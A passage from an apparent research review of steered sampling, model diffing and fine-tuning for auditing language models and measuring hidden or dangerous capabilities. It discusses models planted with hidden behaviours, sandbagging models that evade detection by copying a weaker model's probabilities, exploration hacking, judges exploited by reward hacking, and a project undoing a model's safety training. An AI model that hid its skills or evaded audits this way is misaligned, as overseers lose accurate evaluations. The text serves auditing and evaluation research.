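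*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applied two methods to all 56 models. Adversarial decoding amplifies the logit differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model, to bring out behaviour-related tokens that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest component of the change that fine-tuning made to each weight matrix, in the hope of preserving the behaviour and discarding the training against confession.

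The paper reports that adversarial decoding performed as well as truncation. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* gives truncation success rates of 85% to 98% on models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% on models trained on conversations, where ordinary prompting reaches about 40%. If adversarial decoding matches truncation in both groups, it works very well on behaviours planted through documents but no better than ordinary prompting on those planted through conversations.

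Adversarial decoding still works without the original model, using a reference model prompted to behave safely instead. This is a practical advantage because many outside auditors would not have access to the original.

The success rates for truncation do not account for false alarms. GPT-5 read 15 answers from each edited model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as a success if any guess was correct. A successful audit could therefore contain nine wrong guesses, and a model with no hidden behaviour would also receive ten guesses. An auditor who did not already know which guesses were correct would have to investigate all ten.

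The difference between the two groups suggests that truncation may be undoing the training against confession rather than eliciting the behaviour itself. Before that training, models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time, and those trained on conversations did so 10.5% of the time. The 15 prompts also mostly invited the model to describe its own quirks. Truncation did badly on behaviours that depend on context, which are the ones an ordinary audit is most likely to miss.

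AuditBench behaviours are also not especially rare. When Anthropic tested the models in scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour, all of them showed it more than ordinary models did. The hard part is working out which behaviour to look for. A method could therefore do very well on AuditBench and still be no use for finding a failure that occurs once in a million replies.

Planted facts test amplification more exactly. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters that other researchers had trained on five sets of false facts. They sampled amplified text from openings that gave no hint of the topic, and a second model summarised the text. A judge scored each summary from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or more required specific names, numbers or mechanisms. Amplification averaged at least 4 in 16 of 20 tests. An older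 method that steers with the model's internal activations averaged 2.4.

How much steering contributed to this depended on the model. With amplification switched off, the average was 3.7 for the smallest Gemma model, so ordinary sampling recovered most of what was there. For Qwen3-32B it was only 1.8, and amplification with adjusted settings raised it to 4.4. This is one comparison between two model families, but it suggests steering may matter more in larger models, where other knowledge obscures the planted material.

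The amplified text on all five topics also repeatedly mentioned an invented expert, Dr. Elena Rodriguez, whom nobody had planted on purpose. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her name, and in four of the five sets she appeared in 25% to 56% of the documents. In the set about baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of documents but 49% of amplified outputs, so amplification had exaggerated a real feature of the training data about a hundredfold.

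Steering's success at finding planted material probably overstates how well it would work on ordinary models. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces* reports that training on a narrow topic changes a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that mixing in other data weakens this effect. Commercial developers train on very large, varied datasets, so a bad behaviour they didn't intend may leave a much fainter trace.

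An audit based on finetuning shows why comparison with clean models matters. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes briefly training a model toward a suspected behaviour and checking whether it learns the behaviour more readily than a control does. Training between 3% and 25% of the parameters distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removed the difference, because the controls learned the behaviour too. LogitTilt's goblins look like the same effect. An evaluator could guard against it by applying the same steering strength to a model known not to have the behaviour, and counting only the difference between the two models.

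### Searching over prompts instead

Many auditors leave the model's sampling unchanged and look for prompts that bring out the behaviour. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train investigator agents that write such prompts. If the behaviour is rare, the agent may get no feedback, because none of the replies it sees show the behaviour. Transluce addresses this with a propensity bound, a lower bound on how often a model's replies to a prompt fit a written description. The bound can rise before any ordinary reply shows the behaviour, so it can give the agent feedback as its prompts improve.

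The mathematics is close to that of the lower bound on log Z in steered sampling. As with that bound, a poor proposal can put this one far below the true rate, so a low value does not prove that the model is safe.

Prompt search produces findings that need less interpretation than steered replies, which leave open whether the model would ever have written them unaided. When an auditor finds a prompt that produces harmful advice, the model gave that advice without steering. The auditor can send the same prompt another hundred times and count the harmful replies. The test can include the deployed model's system prompt and filters, and it works on commercial models that return only text.

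BLOOM-WILT compares changing the user's messages with steering the model's replies. On Qwen's self-harm scenarios, two methods that altered the user's messages token by token scored 32% and 34%, below the 51% from eight plain attempts. They also produced garbled messages that no user would type. G-PAIR's messages were fluent and scored 66%, against 99.5% for LogitTilt. The comparison is less one-sided than these scores suggest, because G-PAIR's score describes unsteered replies, while LogitTilt's describes replies that the sampler pushed toward the behaviour. G-PAIR's score is therefore direct evidence about the model, though only about how it responds to an auditor who is trying to get a bad answer. Real users may seldom press in the same way.

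Prompting alone can be enough to reveal an unsafe disposition. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* stress-tests a model's safety training by amplifying the difference between two lines of reasoning. Its main finding is that the model wrote detailed misinformation without any amplification when asked to adopt a particular persona.

Prompt search also misses some dispositions. Google DeepMind built an agent that sends prompts to two models and looks for systematic differences in their replies. It rarely reported a difference between identical models. But when the researchers gave it a version of Gemma-2-9b trained to assume that the user is female, it missed that assumption in 50 runs. It reported instead that the altered model wrote shorter answers and mentioned less often that it was an AI. The spot-checked differences appeared to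 be real, and they may have been more conspicuous than the planted one.

Steering a sampler toward gendered assumptions would have been more likely to reveal this disposition, but someone would have had to suspect it first. Amplification doesn't require that suspicion, though the shorter answers and missing disclaimers might have dominated its output too.

### Evidence from frontier models

Prompt-based auditors have the stronger record on the most capable models. Google DeepMind's agent compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro and found that the older model often added suicide helplines when refusing requests about weapons or violence that did not mention self-harm. The fault is minor, but it is a real difference between two commercial models that a fixed test set could easily have missed.

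There is little evidence on whether steering finds dispositions that ordinary audits miss. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes the use of logit diff amplification in the model's pre-release audit, so at least one leading developer has used the technique on a frontier model. The audit's main conclusion was that the model had become better during training at recognising tests, and that this influenced some of its behaviour. Anthropic credits this finding to a combination of model comparison, probing and experiments on the model's internal state, so it is hard to say what amplification would have found by itself.

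The other steering results come from open models, with 3 to 4 billion parameters in BLOOM-WILT, 1 to 8 billion in Aranguri and McGrath's experiments, and up to 32 billion in Brzozowski and colleagues' experiments. None of these experiments shows that steering a frontier model reveals a disposition that a good prompt-based audit would miss. Developers could compare the two methods on their own models, but outside researchers usually lack access to the logits required for steering.

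Larger models may also be harder to audit for a reason that steering does not address. Skapars and Manino acknowledge that BLOOM's scenarios can be artificial, and that a capable model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. LogitTilt makes misbehaviour more likely within a scenario but does not make the scenario more realistic. Anthropic believes that even perfectly understanding how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough, and that auditors also need to observe its normal behaviour in realistic, high-stakes settings.

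## Whether steering reveals dangerous capabilities

LogitTilt and model diff amplification make a model more likely to misbehave, but how dangerous a model is also depends on how competently it would misbehave. A model may refuse to help with a cyberattack even though it could give working instructions. A judge that scores willingness would rate that model less dangerous than one that agrees to help but describes an attack that would fail. To measure skill, the evaluator needs a way to check whether answers are correct, such as an answer key, software tests or an expert.

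Steering toward correct answers creates a new problem, because the checker may contain knowledge that the model lacks.

### Information from the checker

Suppose a model has no information about the four-digit PIN that opens a safe, so each PIN it generates has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. An evaluator who knows the PIN builds a checker from it and steers the model toward outputs that pass. The steered model now gives the right PIN every time, although the model itself still has no information about it. The checker supplied all 13.3 bits of information needed to pick one PIN out of 10,000 (a bit is the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question).

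The same calculation works for any task. If one unsteered output passes the check with probability p, then:

information supplied by selection = log₂(1 ÷ p)

The information that steering must supply to make a model succeed at a task is 1 bit if the model already succeeds half the time, and about 20 bits if it succeeds once in a million tries. This equals the divergence between the target distribution and the base model, measured in bits instead of nats. An evaluator who draws N outputs and picks one can supply at most log₂ N bits, so choosing the best of 256 supplies at most 8 bits.

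The mistake comes from reporting the steered success rate without importance weights. In the PIN example, each steered output has a weight of 1 in 10,000, so the weighted estimate of the success rate is still 0.01%.

The checker can contribute a lot even when the model is skilled. Suppose the task is to write a program and one attempt in 10,000 works, so the checker again supplies 13.3 bits. If only one sequence of 200 tokens worked, finding it by choosing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 would take about 3,100 bits, and the model would have supplied nearly all of them. In practice many programs would work, which lowers the total, but random choice would still almost never produce one. To see how much the model's skill matters, the evaluator can give a much weaker model the same checker and the same number of attempts.

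### When users have a checker too

Many users can check answers themselves. A programmer can compile the code a model writes, run it against a test suite and throw away whatever fails. If one attempt in 100 works, the programmer gets a working program after about 100 attempts, so the steered success rate fairly describes what they can achieve. Someone trying to open a safe with a four-digit PIN can also check each guess, but they could try all 10,000 PINs without a model, so the model is only dangerous if it makes the search much shorter.

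The time and money needed to check attempts matter as much as those needed to sample them. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents, describes capability with two curves that plot an agent's score and a human's score against how much each spends. If an attempt costs ten cents and checking is free, a success rate of one in 10,000 means an average cost of $1,000 per success. If every check is a laboratory experiment that takes a day, the same rate means an average wait of 27 years. An evaluator who steers with an instant answer key would see no difference between the two tasks.

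A user may also want reliable performance rather than one success. *ExplorationBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems discover the rules of an unfamiliar environment, ranks systems by their best result in n attempts. This can place a system with one strong attempt and many failures above one that does moderately well every time, so the paper also reports the average and every individual result. A steered capability test could do the same.

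### Steered sampling on mathematics problems

Most evidence on steering and skill comes from mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Feng and colleagues applied twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which copies promising partial outputs and drops weak ones, to two 7-billion-parameter models. Their twist function estimates whether a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. They trained it on other problems, without the answers to the test problems, using the contrastive method from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. This avoids the PIN problem, although some of the measured skill may come from the twist function rather than the model.

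They use the square root of the estimated value as the twist because it reduces the variance of the weights when the base model writes the text. In the a/b example, the square root would leave 56% of particles beginning with a and 44% with b, instead of 15% and 85%. The sampler therefore keeps more of the unpromising openings, some of which may succeed.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Every method except greedy decoding used 240 samples per problem and chose the final answer by vote. In a weighted vote, a trained model determines how much each solution counts.

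| Method | Llemma-7B, GSM8K | Llemma-7B, MATH500 | DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | DeepSeek-7B, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, one answer | 38.2 | 19.4 | 61.2 | 30.8 |
| Ordinary samples, majority vote | 72.5 | 41.2 | 86.4 | 52.8 |
| Ordinary samples, best weighted vote | 79.2 | 43.6 | 89.5 | 55.2 |
| Steered samples, majority vote | 78.1 | 44.2 | 89.5 | 55.6 |
| Steered samples, weighted vote | 80.4 | 46.4 | 91.7 | 60.8 |

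Steering improved on the best weighted vote by 1.2 to 5.6 percentage points. Sampling many times and taking a majority vote had a much larger effect, more than doubling Llemma's score on MATH500. The comparison also holds the number of samples equal, not the amount of computation. Steering has to score partial solutions, and particles that finish a step early have to wait for the others.

Feng and colleagues discard any training problem that the model solves in all of its sampled attempts or in none. The twist function therefore learns nothing from problems that the model never solves in ordinary sampling. This limitation matters more for dangerous tasks, because an evaluator checking whether the model can do more than ordinary sampling shows would care most about those problems.

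### Steering without a checker

Another group of samplers uses no checker or reward at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sample from a sharpened version of the model's own distribution:

σ(x) ∝ p₀(x)^α

Setting α above 1 makes the model's already probable outputs more probable, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token's probabilities separately. As in transition path sampling, the sampler repeatedly rewrites the end of the text and accepts or rejects each revision, but it builds the output one block at a time.

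Power sampling, as they call it, can only amplify what the model knows. The PIN example shows the difference from steering with a checker:

| What the model knows | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling, α = 4 | Steered by a checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every PIN is equally likely | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100% |
| The right PIN is 10 times as likely as any other | 0.1% | 50% | 100% |
| The right PIN is a tenth as likely as any other | 0.001% | 0.000001% | 100% |

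The checker gives all three models a perfect score. Power sampling distinguishes between the first two but makes the third appear even less knowledgeable. A model trained to hide its knowledge could behave like the third. So could a model trained to refuse, because its most probable reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. This is a serious drawback for capability tests on safety-trained models.

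On ordinary tasks, power sampling came close to the results of GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, which Karan and Du trained on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of MATH500 problems and HumanEval programming tasks solved with a single final answer:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
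| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

Lowering the temperature needs no extra computation and accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary sampling in all four columns. Power sampling adds another 3 to 15 points, but it generates almost nine times as many tokens on MATH500. A fairer baseline would be a majority vote over nine low-temperature answers. Against it, the gap on mathematics would probably be smaller, given how much voting helped in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

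Particle methods can make this kind of sampling much faster. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* compares its adaptive particle sampler with serial rewriting on MATH500, at 128 times the ordinary sampling budget. With serial rewriting, the slowest 5% of problems took at least 1,318 seconds each. The particle sampler reduced that to 73.7 seconds and solved 80.6% of the problems. It also exceeded the accuracy at which best-of-n sampling stops improving.

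These gains may not carry over to other skills. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across different questions, a model's more probable answers were often more accurate. But among repeated answers to the same question, which a sampler has to choose between, probability did not consistently predict correctness. Changing the method or its settings to produce more probable text did not reliably improve accuracy either.

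The models in these studies are also small. *Free Lunch Uncertainty* (2026) used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters to test its sampler, which starts with a few particles and adds more when the results look uncertain.

### Many attempts compared with reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on answers the model could already produce, an evaluator with a checker could find the same answers by drawing more samples from the original model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

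The trained models were better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, for example, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. The two models in each comparison always had the same number of attempts, although their answers could differ in length.

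Some of those successes could have been luck. Answers in AIME, a mathematics competition used as a benchmark, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses at a problem have a 23% chance of including the right answer. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that the original model solved least often. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, and for five of six in the 2024 AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Luck matters less for programs, because a wrong program will almost never pass a full set of tests.

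Fine-tuning on examples can follow a similar pattern. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters outperformed the original when given few attempts. With more attempts, all of them reached the same ceilings, 93.3% on the 2024 AIME and 99.2% on the hardest MATH500 problems. Scores that high leave little room for any method to show an advantage, so this is weak evidence about harder tasks.

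Reinforcement learning sometimes enables a model to solve problems that the original model fails even with many samples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), training on problems near the limit of what the model could solve raised pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, above the original model's level. Standard training raised it little or lowered it. Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, can add skills that the original lacked. An evaluator who only draws more samples from the original model would therefore miss capabilities that a determined developer could add through training.

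### Models trained to hide their skills

Researchers can test elicitation methods on models whose skills they have deliberately hidden. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models that show certain skills only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Researchers can use the password to measure the model's real ability. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden skill fully, and sometimes also recovered skills locked with different passwords. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when no good demonstrations exist, for example because the model is better at the task than any human.

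In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which secretly underperformed on some tests, and the other team tried to identify those two. Using prompting and reading transcripts, the second team misclassified four of the five models. Training on a single correct demonstration exposed one of the underperforming models, and later analysis showed it would have exposed the other too. Training the models not to refuse recovered none of the hidden capability.

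That last result counts against samplers that steer toward compliance. The underperforming models gave wrong answers, as a weaker model would, rather than refusing, so making them more compliant would not have helped.

Steering toward correct answers could also fail. Taylor and colleagues' first team found that training a model to copy a weaker model's token probabilities, instead of only its chosen tokens, helped it avoid detection. If the copy were perfect, the model hiding its skill would give each possible answer the same probability as the weaker model does. A sampler that relied on those probabilities would produce the same results for both, whatever checker the evaluator used. The evaluator could still tell the models apart by fine-tuning them, because fine-tuning changes the weights, where the skill remains.

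Imitation is imperfect in practice, and some evidence suggests that steering an output can recover part of a hidden skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that setting the opening words of the reply partly restored the performance of password-locked models without training or demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness as steering, since it can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has produced one. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to avoid good answers on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden skills, but fine-tuning on example solutions quickly recovered them. Twist learning would probably have struggled too, because it would have lacked positive examples. This weakness matters in practice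 because leading laboratories already use reinforcement learning to look for dangerous capabilities before release, according to Jang and colleagues.

Fine-tuning can also give misleadingly high scores. After training on one demonstration, most of Taylor and colleagues' models won nearly every game of tic-tac-toe. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves. The demonstration supplied the answer, as the checker did in the PIN problem. On other tests, some honest models still improved by 10 percentage points. The second underperforming model gained about 35 points on a hacking test, although the password raised its score by only 13. Fine-tuning therefore measures what a model could do after a little more training, which may be more than it can do now.

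A third way to measure a capability ceiling is to give the agent better tools. Guidelines from METR (2024) recommend using the highest-performing version of an agent, improving how it manages long contexts and spending more computation on choosing each action. Tools can also give an agent a legitimate way to check its work. An agent that can run its own code can test it as a user would, so its success rate needs no correction for information supplied by the evaluator.

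### An expert who picks the next step

None of the mathematics and coding experiments measures a dangerous skill, so they provide only indirect evidence for using these samplers in dangerous-capability tests. In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a related method for such tests, in which a human expert guides an agent through tasks that it could not complete alone. At each step the model writes several candidate actions, and the evaluator ranks them by their probability under the model. The expert takes the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the candidate at position i counts as log₂(i × (i + 1)) bits of help, and the evaluator uses the total to estimate how often the agent would succeed unaided.

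In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) point out that this method is a form of importance sampling with the wrong weights. Even when the expert takes the first candidate, it halves the estimated success rate at each step. An agent that needed no help over ten steps would therefore have an estimated success rate of 1 in 1,024. In tests with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, the estimates were consistently too low and bore little relation to the true success rates.

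A second method from the same Google DeepMind work divides a task into milestones and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each one from the last. It resembles multilevel splitting, and it was accurate when a run had to pass every milestone in order. When only the final answer counted, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% confidence interval for seven out of ten tasks, because agents often succeeded by routes that skipped a milestone. Højmark and colleagues suggested Weighted Ensemble as a possible replacement, which would allow any route to success and still give an unbiased estimate. Liu and colleagues adapted Weighted Ensemble to language models two years later.

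Underestimating a dangerous capability is worse than overestimating it. These two methods make capable agents look safe, whereas a checker can make a model look too capable, as the PIN example shows. An evaluator who steers an agent therefore has to calculate how much the steering helped, because a rough penalty can be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### Choosing between steering and fine-tuning

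The argument for fine-tuning is that it usually reveals more capabilities than steering, often with only a few demonstrations. It also works on models that give wrong answers on purpose, where steering may have nothing to amplify. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune it, so for open models the score after fine-tuning reflects a real threat. Jang and colleagues cite a comparison of several techniques on password-locked models in which fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

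The argument for steering is that it needs only a way to recognise a correct answer, which is often much easier than writing one. For example, an evaluator may be able to test a program by running it, even if no one on the team could have written it. Steering also does not change the model's weights, so a correct answer shows what the existing model can produce. The answer's importance weight indicates how many attempts a user with the same checker would need, which fine-tuning does not show for the original model.

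Fine-tuning should be the default where good demonstrations exist. Where they don't, a steered sampler could find a few correct answers, and the evaluator could then fine-tune the model on them and test it on new problems. This would fail if the model almost never produced a correct answer, and if the correct answers were only lucky guesses, they would make poor training examples. Password-locked models would be a good place to try this approach, because entering the password reveals the model's true skill, which the evaluator can compare with the result.

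## What a steered sample shows about the deployed model

Suppose an evaluator steers a chatbot toward encouraging self-harm and gets a reply that does so. The evaluator would like to conclude that the deployed model is disposed to encourage self-harm in real conversations. That conclusion requires five things to be true:

1. The deployed model can produce such a reply with its own sampling settings and filters.
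2. It produces replies of this kind often enough to matter.
3. The reply really encourages self-harm, and the judge has not made a mistake.
4. The harmful content comes from the model and not from the steering.
5. The model treats real users the way it treats the evaluator's test.

A person who reads the reply can usually settle whether the judge was right. The other four need further evidence.

### Texts that the deployed settings rule out

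Without sampling cut-offs, a model gives some probability even to a page of random letters, so we learn almost nothing about the model by showing that it could produce a harmful text.

Sampling cut-offs can make some outputs impossible. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) gives the example of GPT-2, which assigns "is" a probability of 0.96 after "My name". With top-p at 0.95, "is" is the only word allowed, so the model can never write "My name was".

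A failure can disappear in the same way. Suppose a model opens its reply with a refusal 97% of the time and with agreement 3%, and misbehaves whenever it agrees. The measured failure rate will be 3% when sampling without cut-offs and zero with top-p at 0.95. Cut-offs can also make a failure more common if the tokens they remove would have led to harmless replies.

Truncated sampling can also make natural-sounding text impossible to generate. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) checked which words in human writing five open models could have produced. Top-k at 50 ruled out 8.1% of the human-chosen tokens, and top-p at 0.95 ruled out 3.9%. If those exclusions were independent, only about 2% of 100-token human passages could be generated with top-p at 0.95, although Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the exclusions can depend on one another.

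In BLOOM-WILT, the audit that steered four small open models, Skapars and Manino sampled without top-k or top-p limits. The least probable token in the steered self-harm transcripts from Qwen3.5-4B had a probability of about 1.3 in 10,000, just above LogitTilt's floor. LM Studio, an app for running language models, lists a default top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95 on its *qwen3.5 4b* page, and these limits would almost certainly have removed that token. A user with those defaults could then never get that transcript word for word, though they might get the same advice in other words. The unsteered transcripts contained even less probable tokens, so unsteered sampling has the same problem.

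An evaluator with access to the logits can deal with this by calculating each text's base probability under the deployed settings. A text that contains a removed token then gets an importance weight of zero.

### The probability of a text and of a behaviour

The behaviour's probability is Z, the total probability of all the texts that show it, so a high probability for one of those texts does not make the behaviour common.

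In the Qwen self-harm test, the unsteered model assigned the steered replies a geometric mean probability of 37.1% per token, compared with 27.5% for the baseline's replies. Raising each mean to the power of the reply's length gives the probability of a typical reply. For 100 tokens, this probability is about 10⁻⁴³ for a steered reply and 10⁻⁵⁶ for a baseline reply.

The steered reply is ten trillion times as probable as a typical harmless reply, but the unsteered model still writes mostly harmless replies because there are so many more of them. If 10³⁷ different harmful replies each had a probability of 10⁻⁴³, the model would misbehave once in a million replies, and if there were 10⁴² of them, it would misbehave once in ten. Nobody can count these replies directly, but an evaluator can use importance weights to estimate their total probability from a sample.

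The per-token average is also easy to inflate. LogitTilt adds two sets of log-probabilities, which concentrates sampling on the most likely tokens whatever the text is about. When Skapars and Manino raised the temperature to offset this, the average fell from 37.1% to 31.7%, while the behaviour rating stayed at nearly 98%. More than half of the apparent advantage over the baseline therefore came from sharper sampling.

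A judge's rating has the same limitation. Skapars and Manino say their ratings measure "how readily a behaviour can be elicited", not necessarily how often it occurs. In Qwen, steering raised the ratings for political bias and self-harm encouragement by similar amounts, but it took 63 unsteered replies to match one steered reply for political bias and 898 for self-harm encouragement.

### When most of the flagged outputs are harmless

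As in the earlier example, suppose a behaviour occurs once in a million outputs and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. The judge would then raise about 100 false alarms for every real case, so the measured rate would be about 101 times the true one even if the judge caught every real case.

Statisticians have a standard correction for this. Let θ be the true rate, r the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. Then:

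measured rate = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

θ = (measured rate − f) ÷ (r − f)

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) uses this correction and shows that false positives matter far more than missed cases when the behaviour is rare. But to estimate a rate of one in a million to within about 50% with this correction, the evaluator would have to know f to within 0.5% of its value, which would take about 400 million harmless outputs with reliable human labels.

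Having people read the flagged outputs takes much less effort. About ten in 1,000 would be real cases, enough to estimate the true rate to within roughly a third. Finding 1,000 flagged outputs would still take about ten million unsteered rollouts.

Steering toward the real behaviour can reduce false alarms, but it makes the remaining ones more damaging. Suppose 90% of the steered outputs misbehave and the other 10% resemble the base model's ordinary replies. Each ordinary reply then has a weight of about 10. In a run of 1,000 outputs, there is a 1% chance that the judge wrongly flags one of these replies. If it does, that mistake adds 1 percentage point (10 ÷ 1,000) to the estimated failure rate, or 10,000 times the true rate. An evaluator should therefore read the flagged outputs with the largest weights first.

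Judges also miss real cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge for agents that handle transactions that caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns. In one part of the study, it flagged nothing. The formula cannot recover the true rate from a result like that, so the evaluator needs people to label some of the outputs that the judge passed.

Scores also depend on the wording of the judge's instructions. Skapars and Manino took conversations steered toward one behaviour and scored them with the instructions for each of the other behaviours. Self-harm conversations scored 76% for reinforcing delusions, and even the goblin conversations scored 31.5%. Some of this overlap is real, since a reply that encourages self-harm may also confirm a false belief. But Skapars and Manino consider the delusion instructions too broad, so the near-perfect delusion scores under steering are weaker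 evidence than they appear.

### Steering toward the judge's mistakes

A sampler that learns from the judge's scores can learn to produce false alarms. If the judge sometimes gives high scores to harmless replies containing certain medical terms, the sampler will favour those terms, because a mistaken high score rewards the sampler as much as a correct one.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a problem with Rainbow Teaming, a system that searches for varied prompts that make a model respond unsafely. An early version chose which prompts to keep by a reward model's score. The search found prompts that exploited errors in that score instead of ones that made the tested model respond unsafely. The researchers switched to a judge that compares responses with one another, which was harder to exploit.

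Simply drawing more samples can have a similar effect. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that evaluating many candidate replies raises the chance that at least one triggers a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an evaluator who draws 100 and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of recording a failure even if all 100 are harmless.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which pushing harder on an imperfect score must eventually reduce true quality. In a safety test, true quality means how clearly the outputs show the target behaviour. An evaluator can look for the point where quality starts to fall by steering at several strengths and having a second judge, not used for steering, rate the outputs. If the steering judge's ratings keep rising while the second judge's fall, the extra steering is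 producing outputs that the steering judge overrates.

BLOOM-WILT's steered results held up well when Claude Sonnet 4.6 rescored them. The score for the method that changed only the user's messages fell from 66% to 55%, so searching over prompts can exploit a judge too. But a second language model may make the same mistakes as the first, and only human readers can rule that out.

### Content that comes from the steering

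Steering can also add its own content to a reply. For example, LogitTilt can give the model hidden instructions to play a character, whose tone and favourite themes may then appear in the steered reply. A developer who read such a reply might conclude that the model tends to be cruel when users are in distress, even though the cruelty came from the instructions.

Some samplers steer only the opening of a reply and let the base model write the rest. The base model's probabilities depend only on the text so far, so it continues a steered opening with the same probabilities as if it had written that opening by chance. (This assumes that the software recalculates the model's internal state from the text, without any leftover steering.) The continuation is therefore evidence about what the model does after that opening, although without steering the model might write that opening only once in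 a billion replies.

Models also respond differently to text they would not have written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that chat-trained models' entropy, a measure of their uncertainty about the next token, was three to four times lower on their own text than on other text. They traced part of this difference to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, and showed that changing the signal changed the entropy.

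An opening full of unlikely tokens would probably make the rest of the reply more varied, and perhaps stranger, than the model's usual writing. The difference between a model's own text and other models' text was close to zero at about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. Experiments that steer small models may therefore reveal little about how a large one would react.

Some models can detect text that an evaluator has inserted into their replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models harmless either-or questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. For questions on which a model's preference was stable, they inserted text arguing for the other option. When the text was inserted into its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from the inserted position 48.6% of the time. When asked directly,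 it identified between 9% and 35% of opposing insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never identified its own text as inserted.

Noticing and reverting often occurred separately. A mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, while a mismatch with its preferences mainly affected whether it reverted. A model that begins a harmful reply under steering and then refuses may therefore be reacting to the content, as it might after a rare mistake of its own, and that would be a good sign for safety.

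A model that disowns the text is harder to interpret. In tests that gave models a record of seriously harmful actions and asked them to continue, Claude Opus 4.5 said in 88% of cases that the earlier messages were not its own. Wang and colleagues had no comparable records that the model had written itself, so they could not measure how often it would wrongly disown those. They also found that the testing software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and that removing the tags substantially changed how often models disowned the text. Steered samples drawn token by token need not contain such tags, but an evaluator who copies a steered opening into a new conversation could introduce them.

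### A sampler that produced pleas to stop

Strange outputs can be hard to interpret, as Zygi Straznickas's first-hand account *Why White-Box Redteaming Makes Me Feel Weird* (2025) shows. It describes a project to undo some of the safety training of a small open model. Straznickas later explained in the comments that the project involved training a twist function to steer toward harmful replies, using the framework from *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*.

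During one run, some outputs read like distress and pleas for the process to stop. As Straznickas remembers, a bug in the code assigned each token's penalty to the next token. Training still removed some of the model's tendency to refuse, but it also changed the weights in fairly random ways.

Straznickas and the readers who commented offered several explanations:

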